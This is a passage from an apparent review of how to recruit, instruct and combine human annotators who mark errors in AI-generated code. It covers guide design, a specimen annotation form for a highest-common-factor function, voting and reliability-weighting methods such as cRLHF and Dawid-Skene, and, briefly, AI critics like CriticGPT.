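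The source of an explanation still matters, because pointing annotators to a false claim is worse than giving them no pointer. Models can write a wrong explanation even for a repair that passes every available test. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bug in a Java library. The paper's automatic filter looks for contradictions when the model answers further questions about the repair. About 92% of the explanations it flags are wrong, but it misses 36% of the wrong ones, so annotators shown filtered explanations would still see some false ones. Observed values and rule-based translations avoid most of this problem.

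The studies also measure different things. Kaufman and colleagues scored verdicts on both correct and incorrect items, so an aid that only made people more suspicious would not have improved the overall score. The tests of editable comments and verifiable literate programming scored the finished program, after a model had helped repair it. In Yuan and colleagues' user study, every program was wrong at the start, so suspicion was always justified. Some of the apparent benefit might disappear if annotators also had to approve correct programs.

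None of these experiments separates the effect of an explanation's source from that of its focus. Doing so would require showing annotators the same mix of right and wrong programs with either rule-based or freely written explanations, and highlighting a specific claim in half of the explanations of each type.

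## How should the annotation guide and the answer form be written?

Reviewers find far more errors of a particular kind when their instructions tell them to look for that kind. Checklists and prescribed reading orders have added little beyond that. Showing people a few good worked examples is the cheapest training that has worked on a comparably hard task.

### Naming the kind of error

In the holiday-booking experiment, many reviewers found the flaw only after a warning, but by then they were reading the code for the second time, which may also have helped. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, avoided this problem by giving separate groups different instructions from the start. Their 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, reviewed a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws in it. The code wrote a user's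 password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-question checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own count of 28 people out of 41 gives 68%.)

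Across both flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% in the first group to 54% in the other three. The paper's headline figure, that these reviewers were eight times more likely to find a flaw, is a ratio of odds. The instruction that produced the increase was short. The researchers said they were interested in security and defined "vulnerability".

The instruction changed what people paid attention to but could not give them knowledge they lacked. Ordinary reviewers who missed the logged password most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security. Those who missed the use of MD5 most often said they didn't know enough, even when they had been told to look for security problems. The experiment scored only whether reviewers found the two flaws, so it does not show whether the instruction also caused more false alarms.

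Naming one kind of error could distract people from others. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with 85 developers, some of whom saw a comment from an earlier reviewer. In one program, the comment pointed out a crash that would occur if a function received an empty value. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 (62%) found a second bug of that kind, compared with 2 of the 17 (12%) who did not see it. A different bug in the program returned a wrong value, and 14 of the 21 (67%) found it, compared with 14 of the 17 (82%).

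The drop could easily be chance (p = 0.28), but the groups were too small to rule out serious distraction. If the true rate without a comment is 82%, the confidence interval means the rate with a comment could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. In the other program, the comment concerned a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for, and it made no clear difference to how often they found either kind of bug. So a guide should probably use its few reminders for errors that people tend not to consider, such as corner cases.

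### Checklists and reading strategies

The checklists in the security experiment included questions that pointed towards both flaws, but had no measurable benefit. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 called it helpful. A question about whether the code uses a safe method doesn't help a reviewer who believes that MD5 is safe. A few people ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

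*Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested people with less practice at reviewing. The 67 participants worked for a software company in India, and about 72% did not regularly review code. Each reviewed three changes to a text editor. One was small, with 31 lines and three defects, and the other two were large, with nine and ten defects. One group had an 18-question checklist beside the code. Another had a guided version that went through the classes and methods one at a time, highlighted the relevant code and required an answer before the reviewer could move on.

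| Guidance | Small change | Large change A | Large change B | All defects | Mean total time | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 51 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Checklist | 13.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 9.7% | 52 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Guided checklist | 20.0% | 5.9% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 82 minutes | 53 minutes |

Reviewers in every group found so few errors that the differences between groups rest on a handful of finds. The 20% for the guided checklist, for instance, is nine finds by 15 people. There was some statistical support for the guided checklist on the small change and for the plain checklist on large change B, but no clear overall difference. It is clearer that the guided checklist took longer, although a few very slow reviewers account for much of the increase in the mean time.

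Neither experiment shows whether a checklist draws attention away from errors it omits, because both had at least one relevant question for every planted error. An earlier experiment on reading order by Spadini and colleagues hints that it might. Developers who read the tests before the main code found more defects in the tests and as many in the main code, but noticed fewer problems that would make the code hard to maintain. The prescribed order seems to have drawn some of their attention away from those problems.

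Older results with students are mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one study in which a checklist helped students find more issues and raise half as many false alarms. Another, *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), found no significant difference in efficiency. An organiser who wants a checklist anyway should keep it short. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues also recommend questions that need a specific answer and state how much code they cover, such as "for each function", so that readers don't have to keep a whole program in mind.

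### Training with examples

No one seems to have trained non-experts to find errors in generated code and then tested them on new programs. Pădurean and colleagues planted bugs partly to give students practice at reviewing, but their research questions were about how students responded, repaired the code and felt about it, not whether they got better at spotting errors.

The best comparison of training methods, *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016), used difficult web-search questions that each needed several searches. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues assigned 362 to 397 Mechanical Turk workers to each of five groups, four of which did two training tasks before the five test questions.

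| Training | Test answers correct | Workers who completed a test question | Average training pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 53% | $0 |
| Answer two practice questions | 54% | 25% | $2.43 |
| Answer two, then see an expert's solution to each | 51% | 26% | $2.44 |
| Read two expert solutions | 61% | 52% | $0.20 |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 55% | 44% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions gave the best accuracy and required the fewest resources, apart from the time needed to write them. This result is also the easiest to trust, because almost nobody quit when given solutions to read. Practice led about half of the workers who would otherwise have reached the test to quit, and those who stayed were probably more determined, which would raise the practice groups' scores.

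Surprisingly, practice followed by an expert's solution did worse than reading the solution alone. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that, after practice, workers read the solution only to find what they had got wrong. These workers learned to avoid one common mistake, stopping at an intermediate answer. But on the one test question where that mistake did not arise, only 26% of their answers were correct, compared with 43% for untrained workers. Similarly, an annotator who is told only that "the fault was on line 5" might learn about that bug but not how to find the next one. The researchers suggest asking workers to compare the expert's approach with their own, but did not test this.

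If expert examples are too expensive, other workers' solutions may work instead. In a second experiment, workers who checked one short solution and one long one were then as accurate as workers who had read expert solutions (59% in both groups). A subgroup given longer solutions reached 69%, but it had only 34 people and the researchers picked it out afterwards. Correct solutions were not obviously better for training than incorrect ones. That is unlikely to hold for error annotation, where a long, confident explanation of a fault that doesn't exist would teach people to raise false alarms.

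### Disagreement that comes from the task

When annotators disagree, the program may be ambiguous, one of them may be careless, or the task may be badly set up. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using chatbot answers. They had 33 computer science students rate single answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choose between the same answers in pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

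Two students judged each item, and they disagreed strongly on 10% of the ratings of single answers and 13% of the choices between two answers. The items they disagreed on were mostly different in the two tasks, with an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. That may be too strong, because no student did the same task twice, so some of the change could be ordinary inconsistency. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found no sign that choosing is more reliable than rating, although developers often assume it is. Language model annotators agreed with one another more than the students did, possibly because they share biases.

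Correctness is easier to define than quality, so a guide for error annotation can remove more of the disagreement, but it has to spell out the definition. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a guide for sorting political statements about European summits into four categories, such as claiming credit and shifting blame. After several rounds of training, the original team reached an agreement of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other people who had only the published guide reached about 0.43. They may have been worse at the job, but the team had probably also settled hard cases in discussion without writing down the answers. Online annotators would also have only the written guide. Wong and Tan gave their students a guide too, but did not measure its effect.

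### Forms of answer

No experiment has compared the main answer formats on the same programs, so choosing between them requires combining results from different studies.

| Format | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Free marking of lines | Missing a fault because no question covers it | Many false alarms, and different marks for the same fault |
| One question per piece of code | Skipped passages | Many more answers, and flagged passages that include correct lines |
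| Choice from a list of error types | Forgetting unfamiliar kinds of error | Possible neglect of unlisted kinds, and arguments over categories |
| Written reason | Credit for a lucky mark | Time to write it and time to read it |
| "I can't tell" | Guesses that look like verdicts | Fewer labels, and an easy way to skip hard programs |
| Confidence or difficulty rating | Equal weight for guesses and firm judgements | Little time, but people can be confidently wrong |

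Asking a separate question about each piece of code takes many questions, so it suits important programs better than bulk labelling. Adriano and van der Hoek needed 129 questions for 211 lines. Asking for written reasons also adds work, because someone has to score them. In Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently classified 393 reviewer comments before they agreed well enough to divide the rest. They counted a comment only if it was in the right place and would alert a reader to the actual defect, so someone who marked the right line for the wrong reason got no credit.

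Separate fields may make written reasons more complete. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) proposes a structured form because tired reviewers leave incomplete comments. The study tested the design's usability with eight participants but did not measure whether it helped them find more errors.

An "I can't tell" option works only if the pay doesn't reward guessing. Suppose a correct verdict earns a bonus $B$, a wrong one earns nothing, and "I can't tell" earns $tB$. An annotator who is right with probability $p$ expects $pB$ from giving a verdict, so it pays to give one only when

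$$p > t$$

With $t = 0$, even a pure guess is worth making. With $t = 0.7$, people who judge their chances well will give a verdict only when they are more than 70% likely to be right. Overconfident people, like Kaufman and Murali's programmers, will still guess too often. Overconfidence is also why a difficulty rating, which predicted accuracy on Mechanical Turk, may be more useful than a confidence rating.

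### A specimen guide and form

The guide below is for people who know some Python and can run the code. It uses the faulty highest-common-factor function as its first worked example.

> The task was to write `hcf(a, b)`, which returns the largest whole number that divides both a and b. The inputs are whole numbers, zero or greater, and are not both zero. Please look for errors in the program. A program has an error if any allowed input makes it return a wrong answer, crash or run forever. Ignore slow code, odd names and missing comments. Try at least three inputs, including unusual ones such as a zero, or a smaller number followed by a larger one. Work out each answer yourself before you run the program. If the program is wrong, think of a repair that keeps as much of it as possible, and mark the lines you would change. We accept any repair that works, so choose one if you see several. If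 something is missing, mark the last line before the gap and write what should be there. For example, if Program A had no line 6, you would mark line 5 and write "should return a".

```
Program A                      Program B
1  def hcf(a, b):              1  def hcf(a, b):
2      while b != 0:           2      while b != 0:
3          c = a               3          a, b = b, a % b
4          b = a % b           4      return a
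5          a = b
6      return a
```

The form has six questions, and annotators see it filled in for both programs before they start.

| Question | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it do what the task asks? (Yes / No / I can't tell) | No | Yes |
| 2. What inputs did you try, and what came back? | (12, 8) gave 0, should be 4; (8, 12) gave 0, should be 4; (7, 0) gave 7, correct | (12, 8) gave 4; (8, 12) gave 4; (7, 0) gave 7; all correct |
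| 3. Which lines would you change? | 3 and 5 | None |
| 4. Is anything missing? After which line? | No | No |
| 5. What goes wrong, in one sentence? | Line 4 replaces b before a can take its old value | Nothing. Line 3 works out both new values before changing either |
| 6. How hard was it to judge? (1 easy, 5 hard) | 3 | 2 |

Program B is included because it looks like it might have Program A's fault. Someone who has seen only faulty examples could easily reject it. The form also requires an explicit "Yes" for a correct program, which avoids the ambiguous blanks in MacNeil and colleagues' study.

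The answer key for Program A should accept either lines 3 and 5 or lines 4 and 5, and the organiser should compare each annotator's answer with whichever pair fits it better. The organiser can add other repairs as annotators propose them, but should test each one first. For example, changing only line 6 to `return c` makes `hcf(12, 8)` correctly return 4, but `hcf(8, 12)` then returns 8 instead of 4.

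The evidence behind these choices varies a good deal.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| State the purpose and define an error | Experiments with code, though on security flaws and mostly with professionals |
| Leave out a long checklist | Experiments with code |
| Work out expected outputs | Partly experiments with code, by Fakhoury and colleagues |
| Show worked examples first | An experiment with web searches |
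| Include a correct program that looks faulty | Judgement |
| Rules for missing code and alternative repairs | Judgement, prompted by the different repairs that Böhme and colleagues' engineers proposed |
| Ask for a reason | Judgement, with weak support from the Mechanical Turk data |
| Allow "I can't tell" | Judgement |
| Ask for difficulty | A correlation in the Mechanical Turk data |

### Trying the guide out

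A small trial with people who have never spoken to the organiser will expose many of the gaps. Disagreement shows where to look. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, measure it for each item with

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $n$ is the number of annotators and $p_c$ is the share who chose answer $c$. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if everyone gives a different answer. If three of six annotators mark lines 3 and 5 of Program A and the other three mark lines 4 and 5, the score is 0.39. All six are right, so the organiser should fix the rule about repairs rather than dismiss half of the annotators.

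Tai and Li suggest reading five to ten disputed cases of each kind before changing anything. If the guide clearly supports either the annotator's answer or the answer key, the other is wrong. If the guide is vague or contradicts itself, it needs rewording. If the case needs a rule that the existing definition doesn't imply, such as whether `hcf` should accept negative numbers, someone has to decide what the task is. They change the guide only when the same problem recurs in most of the cases they read, and then test the new wording on fresh items. In both of their trials, which used language models as annotators, the changes reduced the errors they were meant to fix.

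Experts can help most at this stage by labelling the disputed cases and giving their reasons. In one study, He and colleagues tried this on transcripts of tutoring sessions, again with language models as annotators. A model used the experts' labels and reasons to rewrite an early guide, and annotators who followed the new version matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time. The figure was 57.8% with a guide that experts had spent six months revising in weekly meetings, and 60.5% with the best guide produced when experts answered general questions about the rules without seeing the disputed cases.

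## How many annotators are needed, and how should their answers be combined?

Combining several people's judgments of the same program removes the mistakes they make separately but keeps the ones they share. A simple vote among three annotators gives much of the benefit of using more when most annotators can see the error, but adding votes makes the label worse when most of them miss it. Giving better annotators more weight can help, but the one method designed for marking lines in generated code has mathematical flaws and little evidence to support it.

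### Majority voting

Suppose five annotators judge a program independently, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 49% of the time, as Kaufman and Murali's programmers were on incorrect assertions, the majority is right about 48% of the time. With 101 such annotators, it would be right 42% of the time.

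In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that adding voters makes a majority vote more reliable if the voters are independent and equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, the majority's chance of being wrong approaches certainty instead.

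The 49% is also an average over items with very different detection rates. Taking the majority of five independent votes from such people would raise the detection rate from 75% to 90% for `any_int` but lower it from 10% to less than 1% for `common`.

Voting on individual lines is more useful for removing false alarms than for catching faults. The annotator in the earlier example catches 70% of faulty lines and wrongly marks 10% of correct ones. Three such annotators, working independently on a 30-line program with one fault, would give these results.

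| Rule | Chance of marking the fault | Correct lines marked, on average | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator alone | 70% | 2.9 | 19% |
| Any of the three marks the line | 97% | 7.9 | 11% |
| At least two mark it | 78% | 0.8 | 49% |
| All three mark it | 34% | 0.03 | 92% |

The "any of the three" rule suits a search for as many faults as possible, provided somebody checks every mark afterwards. Different people may find different faults, and the two-out-of-three rule would discard any fault that only one of them noticed. Even among the hired reviewers in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013), nobody found every fault. If the marks go straight into training, the two-out-of-three rule is safer.

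### Errors that annotators share

All these figures assume that annotators make mistakes independently. If instead three quarters of wrong programs have an error that 90% of annotators catch, and the rest have one that only 10% catch, a single annotator still catches 70% of the errors on average, but voting helps much less.

| Annotators | Every error equally visible | Three quarters easy, one quarter hard |
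|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 21 | 97% | 75% |

In the second case, the first three annotators provide nearly all the benefit, and adding more would never raise accuracy above 75%. *Jury Theorems* gives the general result that, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases where the evidence leads most people to the right answer, plus half the share where the evidence favors neither answer.

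Annotators who work separately still tend to make the same mistakes, because they read the same misleading comment, try the same obvious inputs and have often taken the same courses.

The effect was large among Wen and colleagues' students, though the sample was small. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two students' verdicts should have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, but it was 0.63. The students were agreeing about something other than correctness, probably the results of the simple tests that so many of them ran.

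Mistakes also cluster when people label individual lines. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020), 64 researchers and practitioners labelled each changed line in Java bug fixes as, for example, part of the repair, documentation, or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Four people labelled each line, and a label was accepted if at least three chose it.

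To estimate how often people slipped, the researchers counted lone dissenters on lines where the other three agreed. In production code (the program itself, without its tests and examples), the rate was about 9%. If slips were independent and explained every disagreement, the share of lines without a winning label would be

$$6p^2(1-p)^2$$

which is 4% for $p = 0.09$. The actual share was 14.3%. Most of these disputes were about whether a line belonged to the repair or was a refactoring or an unrelated improvement, so some lines were simply harder than others.

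Herbold and colleagues estimate that only 0.09% of the labels chosen by vote are wrong. But that estimate assumes annotators make mistakes independently, which their own data contradict, so the true figure is probably higher. Their participants also had an easier job than most annotators of generated code because they could see the developers' fix, and they had either a computing degree or at least a year of Java experience. People who know less and have to find the error themselves may well make the same mistakes as each other more often.

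### Weighting annotators by reliability

An ordinary vote counts a beginner and a strong programmer equally. Wong and Tan's cRLHF method gives more weight to people who have answered accurately before. Each annotator marks every line as correct or wrong. The system uses questions with known answers to estimate each annotator's reliability $p$, the probability that a mark is right, then combines the marks with Bayes' theorem.

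The calculation uses log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is zero for someone who guesses, positive for someone who is usually right and negative for someone who is usually wrong. Let $\epsilon_i$ be +1 if annotator $i$ calls the line correct and −1 if they call it wrong. If the line was equally likely to be correct or wrong before anyone looked, then

$$P(\text{line is correct}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\sum_i \epsilon_i\,\text{logit}(p_i)\right)$$

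where $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns the sum back into a probability. Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 calls a line wrong, and two with reliabilities of 0.6 call it correct. The first contributes −1.39 and the others 0.41 each. The sum is about −0.58, which gives a 0.36 chance that the line is correct. A majority vote would accept the line, but cRLHF rejects it because 0.36 is below the threshold of 0.5.

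The program's reward is the share of its lines accepted this way, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the model to increase it. Because this share is used directly, the developer doesn't have to train a reward model on a small set of labels, but people have to mark every program that receives a reward.

### Flaws in the method

The starting assumption that half of all lines are wrong is far too pessimistic. About 95% of the lines in Adriano and van der Hoek's Java methods were correct. Adding $\text{logit}(0.95)$ to the sum accounts for this. The same three marks then give a 0.91 chance that the line is correct, so the system would accept it. Even if only two annotators judged the line, each with a reliability of 0.8, and both called it wrong, it would still be slightly more likely to be correct than wrong.

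A developer who cares more about missed faults than false alarms could reasonably reject such lines anyway by raising the threshold above 0.5. That should be a deliberate choice about how to weigh the two kinds of error, but in cRLHF it is a side effect of an unrealistic assumption.

The method also assumes that each annotator is equally accurate on correct and wrong lines, but MacNeil and colleagues' first-year students identified only about a third of the errors while raising few false alarms. The assumption is especially harmful when most lines are correct. An annotator who marks nothing on a fifty-line program with one faulty line is right about 49 of the lines. If the method gave them a reliability of 0.98 for this, their silence would count as odds of 49 to 1 that a line is correct. Two careful annotators with reliabilities of 0.8 who both marked the faulty line would supply odds of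 only 16 to 1 that it is wrong, so the annotator who marked nothing would outvote them.

The rule for updating reliability doesn't work as written. After each answer, the new reliability $p^*$ is

$$p^* = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\text{logit}(p) + \lambda\mu\,\text{logit}(\bar p)\right)$$

where $\mu$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, $\lambda$ sets the size of the step, and $\bar p$ is the system's certainty about the true answer. Wong and Tan set $\lambda$ to 1, and set $\bar p$ to 1 for known-answer questions. But $\text{logit}(1)$ is infinite. A single right answer would therefore make an annotator infallible, and a single wrong one would make every later mark perfect evidence for the opposite. One of each leaves the reliability undefined.

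The experiment must have used a different rule, because an illustration in the paper shows reliabilities changing by 0.1 at a time, such as from 0.8 to 0.7. Capping the certainty would keep the numbers finite but not make them accurate. With a cap of 0.6, someone who started at 0.5 and got 14 of 19 answers right would end with a reliability of about 0.97, despite being right only 74% of the time. This happens because the rule counts right answers minus wrong ones, so the reliability of anyone who is usually right approaches 1 as they answer more questions. A better estimate would be the share of answers the person got right, adjusted slightly towards one half when they have given few answers.

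When a question has no known answer, the system updates its estimate of each annotator's reliability by comparing their answer with the group's conclusion. If most annotators miss the same fault, they gain weight for agreeing with one another, and the person who noticed it loses weight.

A more basic problem with the reward is that training could favour longer programs that are just as broken, even if the marks are perfect. The faulty highest-common-factor function gets a reward of 0.67, and adding six harmless lines would raise it to 0.83. A test of the whole program would give both versions zero.

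### What the experiment found

Wong and Tan tested cRLHF on 17 open models with 160 million to 15 billion parameters. As coursework, their ten students marked errors in programs that each model had written for 15 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The first 19 questions had known answers. The paper gives the number of programs per problem as ten in one place and four in another, so the total amount of feedback is unclear.

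The researchers then tested each model on two standard sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The main score, pass@1, is the share of exercises a model solves in a single attempt.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in pass@1 | +0.17 points | +0.18 points |
| Models that improved | 8 | 9 |
| Models that did not change | 6 | 5 |
| Models that got worse | 3 | 3 |

On HumanEval, which has 164 exercises, the average gain is about a quarter of one exercise. More than half of it comes from one model, InCoder-6B, which rose from 7.0% to 8.6%. Without that model, the average gain is 0.08 percentage points.

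Changes this small could easily be noise. The researchers drew 100 programs per exercise, so for a model that solves about 20% of the exercises, the difference between two measurements has a standard error of up to 0.4 points from sampling alone. Among the 11 models whose HumanEval score changed, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to three about 23% of the time. Wong and Tan argue that grouping the models by size helps rule out random variation, but ruling it out would require repeated training runs or a comparison with models trained on meaningless labels.

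The results were slightly better when the models had more attempts, with an average HumanEval gain of 1.2 points when one success in 100 attempts was enough. But that score depends heavily on rare successes, and StarCoder2-3B gained 6.7 points on it while getting worse on pass@1.

The paper also doesn't report how accurate the students were, although Wong and Tan had prepared correct answers for the programs and could have counted the faults the students caught. The experiment didn't compare cRLHF with another way of labelling, such as a majority vote or verdicts on whole programs, so even a clear gain would not have shown that weighting the students caused it.

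### Known-answer questions during the work

Known-answer questions are useful with any voting method because they reveal annotators who are careless or unable to do the task. It is better to mix these questions in throughout than to put a block of 19 at the start, because an annotator can be careful for an hour and then stop trying.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to use questions with known answers when paying people to compare language model outputs. Everyone receives a base payment, and those who do well enough on these questions get a bonus. Annotators can respond by working just hard enough to pass. In their mathematical model, this makes the test improve much more slowly as the number of questions $n$ grows, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ instead of the exponential rate that standard theory would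 suggest.

The analysis implies that a question used to check annotators should have a highly certain right answer and look like the rest of the work. In experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional attention checks, which tell people to give a particular answer.

Coding questions used to check annotators can be hard and still have a certain answer. A program that fails a valid test is definitely wrong, even if few people can see why. An organiser who uses only obvious errors will learn who is paying attention but not who can find a missing corner case. Using both obvious and subtle errors lets the organiser measure attention and skill separately. The questions should also include correct programs, as in a trial before hiring.

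Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many known-answer questions to use when each one takes the place of useful work. If someone answers $\ell$ questions in total and the organiser judges them only on the known ones, the best number is roughly $\sqrt{\ell}$, or about 20 out of 400. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error of the combined answers is proportional to

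$$\frac{1}{r}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where $r$ is the number of people who answer each ordinary question and $k$ is the number of known-answer questions per person. Going from one known answer to four cuts the second factor from 2 to 1.25, but going from 20 to 80 barely changes it.

The organiser needs far fewer questions with known answers if they also estimate reliability from how people's answers agree on ordinary questions. For someone who answers 400 questions from a set of 10,000, the rule gives about four questions with known answers. However, the reliability estimate can be badly wrong when its statistical assumptions fail, as they do when annotators share blind spots.

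Both rules come from numerical estimates, such as the prices of household goods, so they are only a rough guide for error annotation. Twenty known programs, half of them wrong, give an annotator only ten chances to catch an error. Someone who catches seven could plausibly have a true detection rate from 40% to 89%. Twenty programs are therefore enough to spot a person who isn't trying, but too few to rank competent annotators.

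The organiser also needs a steady supply of new questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that when the pool is small, questions repeat and workers flag them. *How Many Workers to Ask?* suggests starting with a small set and using the crowd's combined answers to create more. This is risky for code, because if most people missed a fault, the answer key would list the faulty code as correct and the system would penalise anyone who found the fault. Programs from earlier models, with the tests they failed, are a safer source.

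### Separate rates for faults and false alarms

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method does not assume that people are equally accurate on correct and wrong lines. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each true label. Dawid and Skene developed it to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out the mathematics for any number of labels.

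With only two labels, each annotator $i$ has a detection rate $d_i$ and a false-alarm rate $f_i$. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this the two-coin model. A model with a single accuracy per person, like the one in cRLHF, is the one-coin model. If a share $\pi$ of all lines are faulty, the odds that a given line is faulty are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \prod_{\text{marked it}} \frac{d_i}{f_i} \times \prod_{\text{did not}} \frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i}$$

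In the two-coin model, if an annotator has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a mark multiplies the odds of a fault by seven and leaving the line unmarked divides them by three, so a mark is stronger evidence than no mark. The one-coin model gives both answers equal weight. On a 30-line program with one fault, this annotator is right on 89% of lines, so the one-coin model would multiply the odds by about eight for a mark and divide them by about eight for no mark. If an annotator never marks anything, the two-coin model multiplies the odds by one, so their answers have no effect.

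If three such annotators judge that program and two of them mark the same line, the line has only a 36% chance of being faulty, because faults are rare. If all three mark it, the chance is 92%. The one-coin formula with even starting odds would give 89% after two marks out of three.

The method can estimate all these rates without known answers. It usually starts by treating the majority label for each line as true and calculating each annotator's detection and false-alarm rates against those labels. It then uses the rates to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. An organiser who knows the correct labels for some lines can keep them fixed throughout.

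With little data, the estimates can be very overconfident. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) identifies this overfitting as a drawback and proposes versions in which annotators partly or entirely share a confusion matrix. The risk is greatest for faulty lines, because each person sees so few of them. Someone who happened to catch all five faulty lines would get an estimated detection rate of 100%, and the model would then treat any line they left unmarked as certainly correct. For a group as small as Wong and Tan's, a shared matrix would probably be better unless everyone labels a great many faulty programs.

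Dawid and Skene's method still assumes that, given the true label, annotators make mistakes independently. If nine of ten students believe that a program handles an empty list correctly and the tenth knows that it crashes, the method will treat the tenth student's report as a false alarm. More sophisticated arithmetic on the same answers can't fix this, so the organiser needs evidence from outside the group, such as a test or an expert.

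### Which labels to collect again

*How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) proposes adjusting the number of annotators for each program as the answers come in, because a fixed number wastes answers on easy programs and collects too few on hard ones. One rule is to keep asking until one verdict leads by two votes. If annotators are independent and right 70% of the time, this rule gives the right verdict about 84% of the time, the same as a majority vote of five annotators, but needs only 3.4 answers on average.

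The rule works badly for errors that most annotators miss. When only one annotator in ten can see an error, the first two asked will usually approve the program, and the organiser will stop asking. The final label is wrong nearly 99% of the time, after an average of 2.4 answers. Early agreement is a good reason to stop only for kinds of error that annotators have shown they can find.

Newer methods use a machine learning model to choose which labels to check. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) trains a model to find labels that are probably wrong and sends those items back for review. It argues that asking the same expert again is statistically equivalent to asking several people. If a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of missing an error each time, the chance of missing it three times is one in a thousand. Independence is a reasonable assumption for misclicks and lapses of attention.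 But a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe will give the same answer three times, so for code a second opinion should come from somebody with different knowledge.

Some evidence from real annotators suggests that repeated labels help. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) compared ways of choosing texts and annotators when labels contain mistakes. Collecting several labels for a chosen text tended to work better than relying on the annotator predicted to be best. One of the datasets contained news articles, whose topic most readers can recognise, so the result may not apply to subtle faults that only a few people can see.

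When repeated labels are too expensive, *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) collects one label per item and takes annotators' accuracy into account when assigning items. An annotation project could similarly send short, familiar programs to beginners and save its most skilled annotators for programs with unusual inputs or specialised libraries.

When annotators disagree about a program, discussing it may help more than adding another vote. *HaPy-Bug* (2025), a collection of labelled Python bug fixes, assigned each fix to three annotators, at least one of them experienced. The experienced annotators decided the final labels by consensus, and difficult cases were discussed at weekly meetings. All six annotators had at least four years of Python experience, so the project doesn't show whether novices could resolve disagreements this way. Discussion makes people's answers less independent,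 so annotators should record their own verdicts before discussing a program.

One annotator can sometimes prove that code is wrong. Suppose four people approve the highest-common-factor function and the fifth reports that `hcf(12, 8)` returns 0. The organiser can run that input, and if the result is 0 instead of 4, the function is wrong regardless of the vote. This is a good reason to ask annotators for the inputs they tried, and to run every reported failure before counting votes.

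## Do annotators find more errors with an AI reviewer's help?

An AI reviewer can point out errors that every annotator in a group would miss, which no voting rule can do. In the best-known experiment, paid annotators wrote more complete critiques of code when they started from a model's draft. Later trials suggest that people mostly keep what the AI lists and look for little else, so how well they do depends on the quality of the list. Nobody seems to have tested whether a non-expert adds anything to the AI reviewers available in late 2026, which are much better than those in the published trials.

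### Planting bugs and rating critiques

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. They hired contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, so many were probably more skilled than the non-experts in earlier sections.

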